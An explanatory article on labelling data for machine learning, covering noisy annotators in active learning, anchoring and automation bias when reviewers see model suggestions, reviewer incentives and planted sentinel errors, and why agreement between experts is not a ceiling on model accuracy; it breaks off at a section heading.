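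| | News articles | Consumer complaints | Film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 4 topics | 6 products | 4 genres |
| Annotators | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Mean accuracy | 74.1% | 78.6% | 56.5% |
| Texts left unlabelled | 3.4% | 7.9% | 3.0% |

Annotators skipped far fewer texts than they mislabelled, so letting them abstain removed only a small part of the error. Accuracy also varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 24 points on film plots.

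The researchers trained BERT, an older pretrained language model, on 500 correctly labelled texts and then ran ten cycles on a pool of 2,500. They priced each annotator's labels from 1 to 10 in order of accuracy and allowed 100 units per cycle, which paid for about 20 labels from randomly chosen annotators. They measured accuracy on 10,000 correctly labelled texts and averaged three runs.

Four of the eight methods chose only the texts and picked the annotator at random. These were random selection, entropy (a form of uncertainty sampling), coreset (which looks for texts that represent the whole pool) and BADGE (which combines uncertainty and variety). CEAL and ImpOr chose both the text and a single best annotator for it. ActiveLab and an older method, Incremental, could collect labels from several people for the same text.

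Relabelling methods tended to do better, but no method was best on every dataset. On news articles, ActiveLab, Incremental and ImpOr led. Their advantage over random selection was statistically significant with budgets of 50, 200 and 300, but not with the standard budget. On complaints, ActiveLab significantly beat Incremental and ImpOr, but not coreset, entropy or CEAL. On film plots, Incremental significantly beat every method except coreset, and ImpOr came last. Comparing eight methods in pairs takes 28 tests per dataset, so one or two significant results could easily be due to chance.

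Totakura and colleagues suggest that a small, accurate batch can be better than a large, noisy one. On film plots, Incremental added about four texts per cycle, three of them correctly labeled, while ImpOr added about 28, more than half of them mislabeled. But label accuracy doesn't explain all the results. On complaints, ActiveLab did well even though only 42% of the texts it selected were labeled correctly, compared with 72% under random selection. ActiveLab may have selected harder texts, from which the model had more to learn.

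Another experiment replaced the news annotators with ten machine learning models, as many earlier studies had done. ActiveLab's accuracy peaked at 88.3%, whereas it had passed 89% with human annotators. Most methods' accuracy stayed flat or fell over the ten cycles. The ten models had all learned from the same 500 texts, so they may have shared more mistakes than people do. A ranking of methods based on simulated annotators may not hold for human annotators.

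With human annotators, accuracy rose over the cycles on complaints and film plots but stayed nearly flat on news articles from the start. ImpOr, one of the best methods there, went from about 88.6% to just over 89%. To find out why, the researchers reran ActiveLab starting with only 50 or 100 correctly labelled articles, and accuracy rose. The original 500 had evidently already taught the model most of what it could learn from this process. The later labels were also much less accurate than those first 500, so more correct labels might still have helped.

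Totakura and colleagues say that researchers have not explored stopping criteria for noisy annotators. Random labeling mistakes could delay a criterion such as stopping when predictions stabilize, because a few wrong labels may change the model's predictions even after it has learned all it can. A team with noisy annotators should therefore test its criterion on the original labels from a past project before relying on it.

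### Mistakes that every annotator makes

Every annotator labelled every text, so the researchers could count the texts that every annotator got wrong. The last row of the table below shows how many such texts we would expect if the annotators made errors independently and each had the group's mean accuracy. This is the maximum expected under independence, because differences in skill around that mean would lower the number.

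| | News articles | Consumer complaints | Film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| All annotators right | 272 | 671 | 19 |
| All annotators wrong | 89 | 36 | 16 |
| Expected all wrong, at most | 0.004 | 0.0006 | 1.7 |

The 89 news articles that every annotator got wrong, about 3% of the dataset, are strong evidence that the annotators' errors were not independent. The count also understates shared error, since one correct guess removes a text from it even if everyone else made the same mistake. This may be why film plots, which had the least accurate annotators, had the fewest texts that everyone got wrong.

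One of the 89 articles reports that currency traders were gloomier about the dollar than at any time in 18 months. Its label in the dataset is "World", but nine annotators chose "Business" and one chose "Sports". Another ten people would probably choose "Business" too. Totakura and colleagues accept that the two classes may overlap, and many readers would agree with the nine annotators rather than the dataset's label.

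Relabelling by the same people cannot settle such a case, and the methods described above would rarely select it. A rule based on votes treats a nine-to-one split as nearly certain. If the model has also learned to answer "Business", ActiveLab gives the article a high score, so it isn't chosen for another label. Totakura and colleagues suggest asking annotators for a second choice as well. If many of them put "World" second, the team would know that the classes overlap and could rewrite the instructions.

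A second choice wouldn't help with diet-pill ads if every rater were confident the ads were safe. Finding that mistake would still take someone who knows the rule the raters misapplied. That person should label the ads before seeing the raters' votes or the model's answer, since either could influence their judgement.

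## Do fewer expert corrections mean a better model?

In many projects, experts see the model's answer before they give their own. The model labels every item, and a reviewer accepts each label or corrects it, a workflow called pre-annotation. It gives the team a free number in every cycle, the count of labels that reviewers changed. When that count falls, the model may be making fewer mistakes, or the reviewers may be noticing fewer:

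corrections = model's errors × share of errors that reviewers notice

Suppose experts review 1,000 items in an early cycle and another 1,000, equally hard, in a later one.

| | Early cycle | Later cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Model's errors | 200 | 100 |
| Share noticed | 90% | 50% |
| Corrections | 180 | 50 |
| Errors left in the labels | 20 | 50 |

Corrections fall by 72%, but errors fall by only half. A team that assumed its reviewers caught every error would estimate the model's accuracy at 95%, when it is 90%. The finished labels have also become less accurate, even though the model has improved. The 50 errors left in the labels are all the model's own answers, so training on them reinforces its mistakes.

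The correction count can also stay flat while the model improves. If errors halve from 200 to 100 but new reviewers notice 90% of them instead of 45%, there are 90 corrections in both cycles.

Reviewers also change some correct labels. If they fix half the errors but wrongly change 2% of the correct labels, then at a model error rate of 10% they fix 50 labels per thousand and spoil 18. At an error rate of 1%, they fix five and spoil about 20. At these rates, review adds more errors than it removes once the model's error rate falls below about 4%.

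### How a suggestion changes the label

People who see a starting value tend to give answers close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) tested whether this happens to trained annotators in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*. Five MIT students, each with months of practice, marked which other word each word in a sentence depends on and how the two are related. For each of 360 sentences, one student labeled the words from scratch and a second reviewed the result. Two others each corrected the output of a different parser, a program that does the same task. The three students checking existing labels didn't know whether a person or a program had produced them.

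This gave three gold sets for the same sentences. The table shows the percentage of words where each parser matched the gold label.

| How the students made the gold set | Turbo parser | RBG parser |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, then review | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Correcting Turbo's output | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| Correcting RBG's output | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The parsers were equally good on the gold set made from scratch, but each beat the other on the set made from its own output. On average, a parser appeared to make about 36% fewer errors on its own set than on the one made from scratch.

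To check whether correcting a parser simply produced better labels, the fifth student compared the gold sets wherever they differed, without knowing which was which. The labels made from scratch were preferred about 60% of the time. This rose to between 74% and 85% when a reviewer had approved an answer that only one of the parsers gave. When both parsers had given the approved answer, it was only 52% to 58%. Disagreement between two models can therefore help a team find suggestions that reviewers wrongly accepted.

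A gold set made by correcting a model's output is poorly suited to detecting a plateau, because a new model can lose points for avoiding mistakes that the old model made and the correctors missed.

Large language models have the same effect on less technical tasks. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowd workers pick out themes in quotes from community conversations, with five people labelling each quote. Workers who saw a model's suggestions followed them often enough to significantly change the distribution of labels, and the model scored significantly higher against those labels. These workers also felt more confident, but they were no faster. On the main dataset they took 66 to 91 seconds per quote, compared with 54 without suggestions, though they spent part of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

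The workers failed about 12% of the simple comprehension checks, with no significant difference between those who saw suggestions and those who didn't. A project that relied on such checks would not have noticed the drift. The drift means that the labels were no longer an independent test of the model, though it doesn't prove that they became less accurate, because the themes are partly a matter of judgement.

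In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check carbon emission figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports, a task with definite answers. Some participants had to supply the right figure whenever they flagged a wrong one, and this extra work made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Reviewers might therefore catch more errors if they only had to flag them and someone else made the corrections. People sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who favoured automation, so the number of corrections can change just because different people are reviewing.

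Anchoring also weakens the usual checks on label quality. Beck and colleagues note that agreement between annotators can overstate quality when they have all seen the same suggestions. They also cite earlier work in which errors were more systematic after pre-annotation than in unaided labelling, so pre-annotation can replace random errors with ones that annotators share.

### Specialists and wrong advice

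Experience offers some protection against wrong suggestions, but how much is uncertain. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists were shown suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

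| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The study had no comparison with unaided reading, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reported, so some of the gap could reflect harder mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also cautions that the system was simulated, so the figures do not carry over directly to practice.

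In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the breast screening programme of Britain's National Health Service read 60 cases without AI, then read the same cases six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. For the 14 cancers that the software missed, the median share that readers caught fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. But for the 14 healthy cases that the software wrongly flagged, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%.

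The readers evidently didn't just follow the software, since they dismissed more of its false alarms than they had raised themselves. One explanation is that they assumed unmarked areas were safe and relied less on their own suspicions. But they all read without AI first, and a general tendency to recall fewer patients in the second round would produce both changes. The researchers also chose cases on which the software was wrong nearly half the time. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes the work as a pilot study.

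False alarms from the AI misled less experienced readers in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, which tested nine readers on 20 brain scans. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, the inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. The very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

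Omissions are probably more dangerous for a labelling team than wrong labels. A wrong box on an image gives reviewers something to check, but they can find a missing box only by searching the whole image. A low correction rate may therefore mean that reviewers have stopped searching.

AI assistance can still make experts more accurate overall. A press release from the Radiological Society of North America describes a study in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women and detected cancer more accurately with AI support. Both findings can be true. Suppose an expert working alone is right on 80% of items and a model is right on 90%. With the model's help, the expert is right on 97% of the items the model gets right and 40% of those it gets wrong. The expert's overall accuracy rises to about 91%, but about nine of every 100 labels are still wrong, and six of those repeat the model's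 mistake. Such labels may be good enough to use directly, but they are a poor source of corrections for the model.

### Why careful checking pays less as the model improves

Reviewers may also stop checking because it no longer pays. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, analyse this with a simple model. The assistant is wrong with probability p, and the reviewer catches an error with probability q, which rises with effort. The final label is wrong only if the assistant makes an error and the reviewer misses it:

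chance of a wrong label = p(1 − q)

If the reviewer earns R for each correct label, checking raises expected pay by R·p·q per item. Suppose R is 20 cents, and careful checking catches 90% of errors but takes time worth one cent per item.

| Assistant's error rate | Extra pay from checking one item | Pay per correct label needed to make checking worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 cents | 5.6 cents |
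| 5% | 0.9 cents | 22 cents |
| 1% | 0.18 cents | $1.11 |

At a 5% error rate, a reviewer who cares only about money does better by accepting everything without checking. Yin and colleagues prove that if pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the pay needed to keep reviewers checking grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the model's error rate. They call this incentive collapse.

Spot checks on items with known answers don't solve the problem, because the assistant gets most of those right too, so a reviewer who accepts everything passes. Paying reviewers for agreeing with one another doesn't solve it either. Yin and colleagues show that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, the necessary pay still grows without limit as the assistant's error rate, p, approaches zero. For a risk-neutral reviewer, though, their general lower bound on that pay grows only with the logarithm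 of 1/p. When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/p rises a hundredfold but its logarithm only triples. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a payment rule that postpones the problem considerably.

The argument assumes that reviewers weigh only pay against effort, but real reviewers may also take pride in their work or fear losing the contract. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. That fits the idea that paying for accuracy does little to improve it, but the experiment didn't test incentive collapse, which concerns what happens as the assistant's errors become rare.

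People may also become less vigilant when what they are looking for is rare, regardless of pay. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) warns that annotators who all see few examples of the target can make the same errors. A good model's mistakes are also rare, so reviewers looking for them may have the same difficulty.

### Planting known mistakes

Yin and colleagues propose sentinel items, on which the assistant gives a deliberately wrong answer and the team knows the right one. Reviewers know that some items are sentinels but not which ones, and they earn a bonus for each sentinel they correct. If 5% of items are sentinels and the bonus is 25 cents, a reviewer who checks carefully in the example above earns an extra 0.05 × 0.9 × 25 cents, or about 1.1 cents per item. This exceeds the one-cent cost of checking, no matter how accurate the assistant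 becomes.

Sentinels also make the correction count easier to interpret. If reviewers catch the same share of sentinels as of natural errors, then

model's errors ≈ corrections on ordinary items / share of sentinels caught

In the later cycle of the opening example, reviewers made 50 corrections. If they also caught 50 of 100 sentinels, the estimated total is 50 / 0.5 = 100 errors, of which they missed 50. Allowing only for sampling error in the share of sentinels caught, the total is between about 84 and 124. If they had caught 10 of 20 sentinels instead, the range would be about 71 to 167. The calculation should leave out corrections that made a right label wrong, which requires a second opinion on at least a sample of all the corrections.

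The estimate depends on how closely the sentinels resemble natural mistakes. Yin and colleagues suggest either altering correct outputs or reusing past assistant errors that annotators corrected. Altered outputs are easy to produce in quantity but may look artificial. Past errors look natural, but they are all errors that someone noticed. If they are easier to spot than the errors nobody noticed, reviewers will catch a larger share of them, and the estimate of missed errors will be too low. A team can reduce this bias by drawing sentinels from errors that experts found when they labelled items without seeing the model's answer. It should also record omissions and false alarms separately, since the screening readers responded so differently to each.

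The evidence for sentinels is still theoretical. Yin and colleagues tested their method on survey and protein data, but they used a formula to determine how much effort the reviewers made. Reviewers who learn to recognise sentinels could check those carefully and accept everything else. A team that uses sentinels also has to restore the right answers before training, or the model will learn from the planted mistakes that reviewers missed.

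### Showing reviewers where to look

An easier way to direct attention is to mark where the model is unsure. Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, tested this with 120 participants, who corrected a model's boxes around objects in driving images across 1,800 trials. One condition used an ordinary interface. In the other, each box had a border that ran from blue where the model was sure of the edge to red where it was not. The researchers scored the boxes by overlap, which is the area a box shares with the correct box divided by the total area the two cover. They drew the correct boxes themselves, so they could measure how much each stage added.

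| Stage | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Labels that came with the dataset | 84.7% |
| Model's boxes | 86.9% |
| Model's boxes after ordinary review | 88.3% |
| Model's boxes after review with colours | 89.0% |

Ordinary review improved the model's boxes by 1.4 points, while review with colours improved them by 2.1 points and took 7% less time. Without colours, people mostly adjusted boxes that were already accurate and left the uncertain ones alone, so a count of corrections would have included many that weren't needed.

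The benefit of the colours is less certain than it appears in the table. When the researchers adjusted for the quality of the model's initial boxes, the difference between the two groups shrank to 0.4 points and was no longer statistically significant, although it remained significant on the harder images. The experiment also measured only one pass of review, so it doesn't show how the gain would change over repeated annotation cycles.

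Colours can't help with high-confidence errors and may make them worse, since participants who saw colours edited fewer high-confidence boxes. Colours also can't help with objects the model missed, because those have no box to colour.

A second model can look for some of these errors. In *ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025), one model labels the data, another estimates the chance that each label is wrong, and people review only the most suspicious labels. The researchers report that on most datasets, models trained on the resulting labels came within 2% of models trained on fully human labels, and that the method saved up to 90% of the human cost. Using a different model to check the labels usually worked better than having the labelling model check its own. However, the method assumes the reviewer's answer is correct, and anchoring undermines that assumption.

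### Labelling a random share blind

The most direct check is to have experts label a random sample of items without seeing the model's answers. Suppose the team does this for 200 items in the later cycle and the experts disagree with the model on 20. The estimated error rate is then 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 15%. The 5% correction rate is below this interval, so the reviewers are probably missing errors.

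Some of the 20 disagreements will be the expert's mistake rather than the model's. As in the parsing study, another expert can compare the two answers without knowing where each came from. This comparison also shows how often the blind labels are wrong, which the team needs to know before it blames the reviewers for the whole gap.

Blind labelling can also show that anchoring is not a problem on a particular task. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) compared ordinary annotations, made by people who saw a proposed class for each object, with a small set made without proposals. The proposals clearly shifted the labels in Pascal VOC, which contains everyday photographs, but the effect was weak or absent in KITTI, which contains driving scenes. The effect also varied between object classes. A team that finds no effect on its own data can keep labelling with proposals, which is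 faster, and repeat the blind check occasionally, particularly after the model or the reviewers change.

### Paying someone to check the reviewers

Blind labelling is expensive when each label is a long piece of text. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses captions of 200 to 400 words to describe clips of a few seconds. A model drafts each caption, a trained annotator explains what is wrong or missing, and the model revises it. A second person then reviews each critique and revised caption. Annotators earn a bonus when the reviewer finds no errors, and reviewers earn one for valid corrections. Annotators can appeal to the project's managers, which discourages reviewers from inventing faults for the bonus.

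To measure the value of the second check, the researchers trained one model on the critiques from before the check and another on the critiques from after it. They then tested how often each model scored a corrected caption higher than the original draft. Accuracy was 73.1% without the second check and 89.8% with it, where guessing would give 50%. In another test, they removed a needed correction from each critique, and accuracy fell to 56.6%. Missed errors can therefore greatly reduce accuracy when the labels train a model to judge other outputs.

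The test captions had also been through the second check, which may have favoured the model trained on checked data. The researchers compared data with and without the check but didn't compare different ways of paying for it, so the results don't show how much the bonuses contributed. The annotators were also unusual, because they were chosen from the top 3% of more than 600 applicants and trained for a month.

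In Yin and colleagues' terms, a bonus for valid corrections has the same weakness at the reviewer level. As annotators improve, reviewers find fewer mistakes and earn less for checking. The project's managers could counter this by planting known mistakes among the captions reviewers check.

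## Does disagreement among experts set a limit on the model?

A model can agree with experts more often than the experts agree with each other, as a short calculation shows. Many teams assume that it can't, so when two experts have labeled the same items blind, they consider the model finished once it agrees with the experts as often as the experts agree with each other. Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović made this limit the main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016), and in 2025 Google Research described the agreement among its ad experts as "the ceiling for model performance".

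### What a perfect model would score

Suppose every ad is either safe or unsafe, each expert is right with probability q, and the experts' errors are independent. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement between two experts = q² + (1 − q)²

A perfect model agrees with an expert whenever the expert is right, so its rate is q. If experts are right on 85% of ads, they agree with each other on 74.5% and a perfect model agrees with each of them on 85%. For a model with accuracy p, whose errors are also independent of the experts', the rate is

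agreement between model and expert = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

| Model's accuracy | Agreement with one expert |
|---|---|
| 75% | 67.5% |
| 85% | 74.5% |
| 95% | 81.5% |
| 100% | 85% |

A model that reaches the supposed ceiling of 74.5% is only as accurate as a single expert and could still gain 15 points of accuracy. The same gap appears in Cohen's kappa. If the two classes are equally common, the experts' kappa with each other is (2q − 1)², or 0.49 here, while a perfect model's kappa with an expert is 2q − 1, or 0.70.

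Even when there is no right answer, experts cannot agree with one another more often than the best possible model agrees with them. Suppose that on every ad 85% of experts favour one label and 15% the other. Two experts chosen at random agree 74.5% of the time, while a model that always gives the more popular label agrees with a random expert 85% of the time. The same is true for any split and any number of classes, because the chance that two experts agree is the sum of the squares of the labels' shares, which is never larger than the largest share.

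In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) used simulated annotators to test whether disagreement limits a model. Two annotators labelled items at random with the same probabilities, and a simple model learned from 1,000 of their labels. The model's kappa with the annotators averaged about 0.35, compared with 0.16 between the annotators. The model always gave the likelier label, while the annotators sometimes gave the other one.

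The researchers then made the annotators more consistent, gave them different thresholds, hid one of the annotators' two variables from the model, and added noise to the model's answers. In 46 of 54 combinations, the model still agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with each other. This gap widened when the annotators' thresholds were further apart, because the model learned a compromise between them. All eight exceptions involved a hidden variable. An ad classifier that never receives the search query has the same limitation. The researchers chose how much to hide, so 46 out of 54 doesn't estimate how often real models exceed expert agreement, but an earlier review they cite found 20 real systems that did.

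Treating annotator agreement as a ceiling on model performance can lead researchers to collect new data unnecessarily. In 2015, the creators of one word-similarity benchmark collected new human ratings because models had already matched the level of agreement between annotators on older sets. Richie and colleagues argue that researchers could have kept using the older ratings to improve models.

A team can sometimes show that its model is more accurate than its average expert without knowing any right answers, using a method from *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021). If two experts each have accuracy q, and one being right doesn't make the other less likely to be right, then both are right, and therefore agree, on at least q² of items. Agreement of 74.5% therefore means that each expert is right on at most 86.3% of items, the square root of 0.745. The model's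 accuracy is at least its rate of agreement with the experts' majority label, provided that when the majority is wrong, the model is at least as likely to be right as to repeat the mistake. A model that agrees with the majority on more than 86.3% of items is then more accurate than the average expert, apart from sampling error.

The test is conservative, since with three experts who are each right on 85% of items, a model would have to be right on about 91% to pass. Xu and colleagues concluded that several models of the time for judging sentiment and for deciding whether one sentence follows from another were probably better than the average annotator. That conclusion depends on the second assumption, which fails when the model has learned the annotators' mistakes.

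### When experts share a mistake

If every expert gets the same tenth of the ads wrong, perhaps because nobody knows the rule about diet pills, and labels 94.4% of the rest correctly, each is still right on 85% of all ads.

| | Independent errors | Same tenth wrong for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts agree | 74.5% | 90.6% |
| A perfect model agrees with one expert | 85% | 85% |
| A model that repeats the shared mistake, and is otherwise perfect, agrees with one expert | – | 95% |

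When the experts share an error, the perfect model scores below the experts' agreement with each other, and a model that is wrong on every diet-pill ad scores ten points higher than the perfect model. A team that selects models by this score would discard the better one. It would also overestimate its experts' accuracy, because 90.6% agreement would imply that each expert is right on 95% of ads if their errors were independent. If three experts voted, the test from Xu and colleagues would put the worse model's accuracy at 99% or more, although its true accuracy is 90%.

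A model can therefore exceed the usual level of human agreement by copying one group's habits. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) gives this explanation for its own results. Its models sorted recordings of brain activity into normal and abnormal, and on one dataset they did better than the 82–88% agreement that earlier studies had reported between specialists. A single team had labelled that dataset, so a model could learn the team's judgement. On a related dataset without this advantage, the models only approached the upper end of the human range. *Rule Writing or Annotation*, a much older paper on marking noun phrases, found a similar effect with individuals. Seven annotators scored between 84 and 93 out of 100 against a reference set, and separate systems trained on each person's labels came close to that person's score.

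### How far Google's ad models fell short

Google Research's rule was to stop its cycles when the model agreed with the experts as often as they agreed with each other, or when the model's agreement with them stopped improving.

In each cycle, a language model first labelled a large set of ads using a written description of, for example, clickbait. The team then grouped the ads labelled "clickbait" and those labelled "benign" into separate clusters by similarity. An overlap between a clickbait cluster and a benign one suggested that the model was confusing the two. The team sent experts the most similar pairs of differently labelled ads from these overlaps, giving priority to pairs that covered more of the range of ads. It then split the expert labels at random into training and evaluation sets, fine-tuned the model and repeated the cycle.

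The team also trained the same models on about 100,000 crowd labels per task, compared with 250 to 450 expert-labelled examples. The table gives each group's kappa with the experts.

| Who or what labelled the ads | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Other experts | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowd workers | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Larger model (3.25 billion parameters), expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Larger model, crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
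| Smaller model (1.8 billion parameters), expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Smaller model, crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |

The second condition ended every run. The best models stopped 0.25 below expert agreement on the easier task and 0.40 below it on the harder one, and they agreed with the experts slightly less than the crowd workers did. If the experts' errors were independent, a perfect model would have scored about 0.90 and 0.88 on the two tasks, so the real shortfall would be larger than these gaps. Mistaking expert agreement for the upper limit did no harm in this project because no model got near it.

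Expert labels raised the larger model's kappa by 55–65% but barely changed the smaller model's. Since both models received labels of the same quality, the smaller model's plateau probably came from the model itself, and more expert labels would not have been worth their cost. The larger model may have had the same problem to a lesser degree.

Two features of the evaluation sets make the plateau less certain. The experts labelled pairs that the model seemed to confuse, which probably lowered its score more than theirs, so the gap on ordinary ads may be smaller. The final evaluation sets also had only about 250 and 150 examples, so the margin of error on the larger model's kappa is roughly 0.1 on the easier task and 0.15 on the harder one. The gaps between models and experts are too large to be chance, but a last cycle could have raised kappa by 0.05 without the team noticing.

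Google Research measured agreement with kappa because it did not assume that its questions had right answers. Identifying clickbait takes interpretation, and policy experts can disagree about it even after careful thought. A kappa of 0.81 doesn't show how much of the remaining disagreement came from differences in interpretation and how much came from carelessness.

### Why do experts disagree?

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple and Harvard, gives three causes of disagreement and a response to each. If annotators misunderstand the task or carry it out badly, the response is training and quality control. If the policy is ambiguous, the team has to rewrite it. If annotators hold different values, the team has to discuss whose views should count and how.

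Asking raters to explain every label is expensive, and people often can't accurately report how they reached a decision. The researchers instead inferred each rater's rules from the labels alone. They used 350 conversations in which users tried to provoke a chatbot, each rated by 123 people. They listed concepts, such as "the model asks a follow-up question", and had a language model mark which ones appeared in each conversation. They then fitted simple rules of the form "unsafe if A and B are present, or if C is" to each rater's labels. They also fitted rules to safety experts' labels and looked for rules that a rater followed but the experts didn't.

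Some raters misread the task, which was to judge only the chatbot's reply. They marked a conversation unsafe whenever the user was offensive, even if the reply was harmless. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging a harmful remark, or when it asked a follow-up question that kept a harmful topic going. The experts had labelled these replies safe, but the policy didn't clearly cover them. The researchers accept that the objection to changing the subject has merit.

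The rules also differed between groups of raters. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied warmly and moved on to Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. The researchers don't claim that age causes the difference. Most groups had rules that picked out conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority had marked safe. A model trained on majority labels would not learn these objections.

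This method finds a difference, but people still have to decide what kind it is. Oesterling and colleagues concede that ambiguity and values are often hard to separate, because making a policy clearer usually means choosing between values. The rules are also approximate, predicting 71–83% of the labels in tests with five language models as annotators. A team would therefore do well to read the conversations behind a rule before changing its policy or retraining anyone.

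Ordinary slips follow no rule, so they need a different check. The team can give annotators some of the same items again weeks later. *Consistency is Key* (2023) argues that comparing how often annotators agree with themselves and with one another helps separate the sources of variation, and reports that research on language processing very rarely includes self-agreement. Suppose annotators repeat their own label on 92% of items but agree with one another on 80%. If slips were the only problem, annotators would also agree with one another on about 92%. The 12-point gap comes from different readings of the policy or different values. If annotators remember their first answers, slips will look rarer than they are, and the 12-point figure will be too high.

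In the 2016 Twitter study, annotators agreed with themselves more than with one another in every dataset except one, where many of the Spanish labels were poor. Slips alone would not produce that difference. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, recommends analysing the pattern of disagreement and reporting confidence intervals. The intervals matter here because a gap of a few points between two agreement rates may be due to chance if only a hundred items were labelled twice.

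### What is a label for?

Once a team has dealt with slips and vague instructions, it still has to decide whether the remaining disagreement is error. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that this depends on the role the annotators play. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training with a reward model. Coyne distinguishes three roles:

- **Evidence.** Annotators help the designers find something out. It may be a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, or what a community believes, such as whether it finds the swear words in a song offensive.
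- **Extension.** Annotators stand in for the designers and answer as the designers would if they had time. The designers can overrule any label they disagree with.
- **Authority.** Annotators decide the matter because they represent the public, much as a legislature or a jury does. Their decision gives the designers a reason to act even if the designers think it mistaken.

Agreement between annotators is a sensible check when they report facts or stand in for the designers, because they are all aiming at one answer. It doesn't suit annotators who represent a community's views or exercise authority, since people who represent a divided public ought to disagree. Removing annotators who disagree with the majority improves labels that report facts or stand in for the designers' judgment, but makes the other kinds worse.

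Coyne finds all three roles in published work. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper describes training towards the researchers' own preferences, and they favoured annotators who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. That same year, Anthropic let its crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not select them for agreement. Each choice suits its purpose, but a company would mislead people about who made the decisions if it filtered annotators for agreement with its staff and then presented the result as the public's view.

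Annotation instructions often don't say what role the annotator should take. When asked whether a reply is harmless, an annotator may apply company policy, a personal view or a guess about what most people think. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why agreement is often low in such projects. This is untested, but a team could test it cheaply by giving two groups the same replies and asking one group the usual question and the other a question that names the standard to apply.

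Coyne chooses between the roles according to the kind of question. Factual questions call for evidence, questions about offensiveness call for a sample of the community, and designers are entitled to their own preference on matters of style. He sees the strongest case for authority in political controversies, because many people have a stake in them and no company has a special right to settle them. He therefore recommends separate labelling processes for separate qualities instead of one overall judgement of which reply is better. This costs more, and he acknowledges that someone still has to decide how much each quality counts when they conflict.

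### Training on the spread of answers

If disagreement reflects a real division of opinion, a majority vote discards information. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, criticised treating all variation as noise, which assumes that every item has one true label. The alternative is to train the model to predict the share of people who would choose each label, often called a soft label.

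This needs only a small change in training. Suppose seven of ten raters call an ad unsafe. A classifier usually learns by lowering its log loss, a penalty that depends on the probability it gives to the target label. With a majority label, the target is simply "unsafe". With the spread, the loss for a predicted probability x of "unsafe" is

loss = −0.7·ln(x) − 0.3·ln(1 − x)

| Predicted probability of "unsafe" | Loss on the majority label | Loss on the 70–30 spread |
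|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.39 |

When seven of ten experts give an example one label and three give it the other, a model trained on the majority label can keep reducing its cross-entropy loss by becoming more certain of that label. If the model is trained on the 70/30 split instead, its loss is lowest when it predicts 0.7 for the majority label, and can't fall below 0.61 however good the model is. Training on the ten individual labels has the same effect because their average loss is the same, so a team only has to keep the original labels rather than replace them with a vote.

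The choice also affects how the team measures the model. Accuracy against the majority label counts predictions of 0.7 and 0.9 as equally correct. To tell them apart, the team needs a measure such as total variation, which requires dozens of raters per item.

A 70–30 split may also hide whether the same three people object every time or different people object to different ads. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) reviews methods that address this, including one that predicts each annotator's label before combining the labels. With those predictions, a company could see that an ad it was about to approve would offend most members of a small group.

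Soft labels include raters' mistakes as well as their opinions. If three of the ten raters mark the ad safe because they misread the instructions, the model learns that 30% of people consider it safe, when the right figure might be zero. A team should therefore correct slips and misreadings before it trains on the soft labels. It also needs a rule for turning the predicted shares into a decision, because the ad system has to either show the ad or block it.

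### How much error is unavoidable?

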